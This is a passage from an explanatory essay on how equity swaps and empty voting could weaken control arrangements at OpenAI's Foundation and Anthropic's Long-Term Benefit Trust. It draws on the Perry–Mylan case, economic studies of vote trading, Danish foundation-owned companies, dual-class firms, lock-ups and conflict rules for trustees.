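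A swap lets the OpenAI Foundation keep its votes, though selling half the stake would be simpler. After a sale, the Foundation would still appoint the directors, but it would have fewer votes to protect them from removal. If it held 13% of the stock, opponents would need only 77% of everyone else's votes to remove directors, rather than about 90%.

Anthropic's founders have even less need of a swap, because their majority of the general vote comes from a special share, not their ordinary stock. According to a Reuters report, which appeared as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, those votes end once most of the co-founders have gone. On that account, a founder could sell ordinary shares without weakening the group's control. A swap might let a founder put off capital gains tax, but American tax law treats a hedge that removes nearly all the risk as a sale, so a founder who wants the tax benefit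 has to keep some of the risk. A charity that pays little or no tax on its gains doesn't have that reason to keep any.

Executives have used swaps and similar contracts to hedge their shares. Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon found in a 2001 article that the American insiders who did this were generally senior, and that the deals cut their effective ownership by about a quarter on average. The insiders kept most of their exposure, unlike the hedge fund in the best-known case of empty voting.

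### Perry's votes in Mylan

In July 2004 Mylan Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals with Mylan shares, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009). Hunton, another law firm, noted that the offer gave King's shareholders a 61% premium. Perry Corp., the hedge fund from the Rubicon case, owned a large stake in King and would profit if the deal closed. But the deal needed approval from Mylan's shareholders, who would in effect pay the premium.

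The investor Carl Icahn opposed the deal, and by 17 September his group had disclosed an 8.9% stake in Mylan. Investors began to doubt that the takeover would happen. The gap between King's share price and what the deal would pay for each share had widened from $3.26 to $5.19, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Merger Arbitrage, Beneficial Ownership Reporting and Proxy Contests* (2009). Closing that gap would earn Perry $5.19 million for each million King shares it held.

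Perry then bought 26.6 million Mylan shares (FDAnews, *Mylan's Biggest Holder Set to Unload Shares*, 2005), almost 10% of the company, and became its largest shareholder. According to Compliance Week, the dealers Goldman Sachs and Bear Stearns took on the risk through swaps. If the takeover lowered Mylan's share price by $1, an ordinary owner of 26.6 million shares would lose $26.6 million. Perry would lose nothing on those shares and would still collect its profit on King.

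Perry never cast the votes, because Mylan abandoned the takeover in early 2005 before its shareholders met. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Perry Plans to Sell Stake in Mylan* (2005), the fund then planned to sell its shares day by day and close out the matching swaps as it went.

The SEC's case was about disclosure. *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger* (Haas 2009) explains that the agency thought Perry should have filed a Schedule 13D within ten days of passing 5% ownership. Perry had instead relied on the short form for passive investors, which it could file as late as 45 days after the end of the year. It eventually filed a Schedule 13D on 29 November 2004, according to a later amendment by Perry Corp. Davis Polk's *SEC Charges Perry Capital with Disclosure Violations* reports that the fund settled for $150,000 in July 2009, which works out to about half a cent for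 each Mylan share it had bought.

A small penalty for late paperwork would not discourage a fund from trying this again with the right form, but Delaware's courts might. In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), the state's supreme court accepted a purchase of votes partly because the buyer had also taken on the economic interest. A shareholder could use that reasoning to argue against someone in Perry's position, but the court did not have to decide that question.

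A foundation that hedges half its stake has a smaller interest in the company's success, while Perry had a reason to want Mylan to overpay. Perry's purchase would be easier to repeat at a company with one class of stock than at Anthropic, where even someone holding all the Class A votes couldn't outvote the founders.

### When votes without a stake can help

Economists are less hostile to empty voting than one might expect from the Mylan case. In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues studied share lending in the United States in the late 1990s. A borrower who holds a share on the record date gets its vote and can return the share soon afterward. Lending jumped on record dates, but borrowers on average paid nothing extra for the votes.

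Their explanation is that most shareholders want a more valuable company, but some know more about how to get one. A badly informed owner then gains by letting a better-informed one vote, and has no reason to charge. The pattern of lending fits this. Votes changed hands more often at companies that were performing poorly or whose shares had a wide gap between buying and selling prices, a sign that some traders know more than others. Trading was heaviest when the vote was close, and it was associated with more support for shareholders' proposals and less for management's.

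Some lenders who gave up their votes at a price of zero may have been inattentive, rather than meaning to hand the votes to somebody wiser. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess (2015) found that institutions often call back lent shares before a record date, especially at poorly run companies, so those institutions do value the vote. Kalay, Karakaş and Pant (2014) estimated the value of a vote by comparing the price of a share with that of a combination of options that has the same payoff but no vote. They found a positive value, which rose around special meetings and takeovers. Votes seem to be cheap except in the few contests where control is at stake.

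*Empty Voting and the Efficiency of Corporate Governance* (Brav and Mathews, 2011) models the harmful case. In the model, a hedge fund knows whether a proposal is good for the company, and other shareholders may not. The fund can acquire votes on the record date and keep trading the shares until the meeting. Sometimes it sells so many that it gains if the price falls, and it then votes for the worse outcome. At other times it holds shares and uses its knowledge to vote for the better one.

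The good can outweigh the harm in this model, and is more likely to when the other shareholders' votes are a poor guide to the right decision, because the fund then corrects more mistakes. It is also more likely to when getting votes without shares is expensive, because a fund that has to buy shares to get votes starts out wanting the company to do well.

In *On Derivatives Markets and Social Welfare*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2013) argue that the effect of letting investors trade votes and economic exposure separately depends on whether they can see one another's positions. If they can't, empty voting and hidden ownership can make markets unpredictable, unstable and inefficient. When positions are visible, outcomes become more predictable and can be better than they would be without derivatives. On this basis, the paper defends mandatory disclosure rather than a ban.

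None of these models fits a safety board closely. Christoffersen and colleagues, like Brav and Mathews, judge a vote by whether it makes the company more valuable. By that standard, a delay that protects the public but costs shareholders $50 billion would be a mistake. Free vote lending also depends on the lender and borrower wanting the same thing, which investors and safety trustees often don't. The argument for disclosure applies better, because investors, staff and regulators could judge a foundation's decision to delay a model more fairly if they knew whether it stood to lose $13 billion or gain $6.5 billion.

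### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Many companies in Northern Europe are controlled by foundations whose directors can't keep the profits. Danish examples include the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Economists might expect such companies to become wasteful, since nobody in charge gets rich by running them well.

Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed about as well as other listed companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies had less debt, changed managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners. Less debt would help a safety board in particular, because a company with small interest payments can better afford a delay.

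Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) compared foundations using data on more than 100 Danish companies. Companies were more profitable when the foundation kept its distance from them, for instance by having few people on both boards. This finding counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The study measured profitability, but distance may matter even more for a foundation whose job includes telling the company to stop.

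These studies have obvious limits. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well, so the foundations may deserve little credit for the results. Danish authorities also supervise the foundations. More importantly, the research measures returns, debt and survival. It doesn't show whether a foundation would hold back a dangerous product, since brewers and insulin makers seldom face the kind of choice that worries AI researchers.

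The foundations also have large stakes of their own. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares, close to the share in the example above, and about 77% of its votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on the makeup of the board. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change. The foundation was clearly willing to use its power, but it did so to fix a business problem. If it had passed on the risk of its whole stake through swaps, it might have been less willing to step in.

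### Evidence from dual-class companies

Dual-class companies have at least two kinds of share with different voting power, and insiders usually hold the kind with more votes. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) uses a list of dual-class companies in the United States covering 1995 to 2002. These companies made up about 6% of publicly traded companies, and their insiders held, on average, roughly 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights.

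Insiders' share of the votes at these companies differs from their economic stake, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes. A founder who uses a swap to pass on the economic exposure from half a stake keeps all the votes, so on these estimates the company should be worth less.

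The result is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because founders choose whether to have two classes of shares, and those who do may differ in other ways. The researchers tried to allow for this by using features that predict dual-class status but should not directly affect a company's value. The estimates stayed similar in size but became less certain.

Anthropic is also well outside the usual range. If each of the other six founders owns about as much as Dario Amodei's 2%, the group has 14% of the economic rights and 50.1% of the general vote, a much wider gap than the study's average. Market value also doesn't show whether a founder wasted money on a private jet or gave up money to avoid a catastrophe, because both make the shares worth less.

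### Lock-ups and rules on hedging

Lock-up agreements with the banks normally stop insiders from hedging just after a listing. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, from the law firm Cooley, includes a template that lasts 180 days and bars any "hedging, swap or other arrangement" that passes on the economic consequences of owning the shares. Banks insist on this because a dealer hedges an insider's swap by selling shares, which pushes the price down much as a sale by the insider would. Anthropic's agreements probably have similar wording for the same reason.

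Anthropic's lock-up is unusually large and ends in stages. It covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those employees could receive through options and similar awards, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Up to 303 million shares are released on 15 December and up to another 303 million on 5 January, with further releases over the following year. Once shares are released, the lock-up no longer prevents their owners from hedging them.

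The same count gives 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the offering. Class A is therefore about 58% of the stock, not the 70% used in the earlier examples. In the example where Amazon sells its whole stake, the buyers would get about 10% of the general vote rather than 8.6%.

Officers, non-founder directors, and current and former staff and consultants could sell up to 10% of their locked-up securities from the first day of trading, subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The inclusion of non-founder directors suggests that some outside directors hold stock. If the LTBT chose any of them, then some of the people its trustees put on the board have a stake in the company, even though the trustees themselves do not.

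After the lock-up, the company's own hedging policy matters more. American rules don't require a listed company to forbid hedging, but it must disclose in its annual proxy statement whether employees and directors may hedge their shares. Anthropic will have to make this disclosure before its first annual election of directors.

Federal law forbids the most worrying position in the foundation example. Directors, executive officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed class of shares may not use swaps to bet against more shares than they own. They can reduce their exposure to zero, but they can't gain overall from a fall in the share price. The ban does not apply to OpenAI while it is private.

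OpenAI's transfer policy probably covers a swap by an employee, but without the text of its conflict-of-interest policy, outsiders can't tell whether a director must report a swap or only shares. In January 2024, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had declined to provide the policy, although it had told the tax authorities for years that anyone could see it. In March, after the WilmerHale review, the company announced that it was strengthening the policy.

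### Trustees who hold no equity

Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its trustees have nothing to gain financially. Its prospectus describes them as "financially disinterested", and when the trust appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic".

A trustee with a cash-settled swap would hold no equity but would still have a financial interest in the company, because the trustee would gain whenever the stock rose. A rule against owning shares would not cover the swap. A rule against any financial interest would, though enforcing it would depend on the trustee reporting the swap.

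Someone described as holding no direct equity in a company can still have an indirect stake in it, as Altman did. In 2023, OpenAI said on its website that he held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in the company. OpenAI disclosed that interest, but a company would have to rely on a trustee to disclose a private swap.

Insider trading law gives trustees a strong reason not to take out a swap. Kahn notes that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, so they are likely to know about a serious risk or a delay before the market does. Trading on that knowledge is illegal with swaps as well as shares. But a trustee could have taken out a swap before joining. The rule that makes directors of listed companies report their swaps probably doesn't apply to trustees, because they are not directors and their Class T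 stock does not trade.

Trustees would find it hard to comply with a complete ban on exposure to Anthropic, because once the company joins the Nasdaq-100, anyone with a fund that tracks the index will own a little of it. If Anthropic made up 3% of the index, a trustee with $1 million in such a fund would have $30,000 invested in Anthropic. A sensible rule would allow index-fund holdings up to a limit, ban swaps and options on Anthropic, and require trustees to certify each year that they have none. It would also need to cover rivals and suppliers, since a trustee with a large bet on Nvidia has a financial interest in how many chips Anthropic buys.

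Trustees have already left over conflicts unrelated to derivatives. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny, then head of the policy institute RAND, stepped down to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's work. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and would have no swap or share to declare. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would address that conflict more directly than any rule about derivatives.
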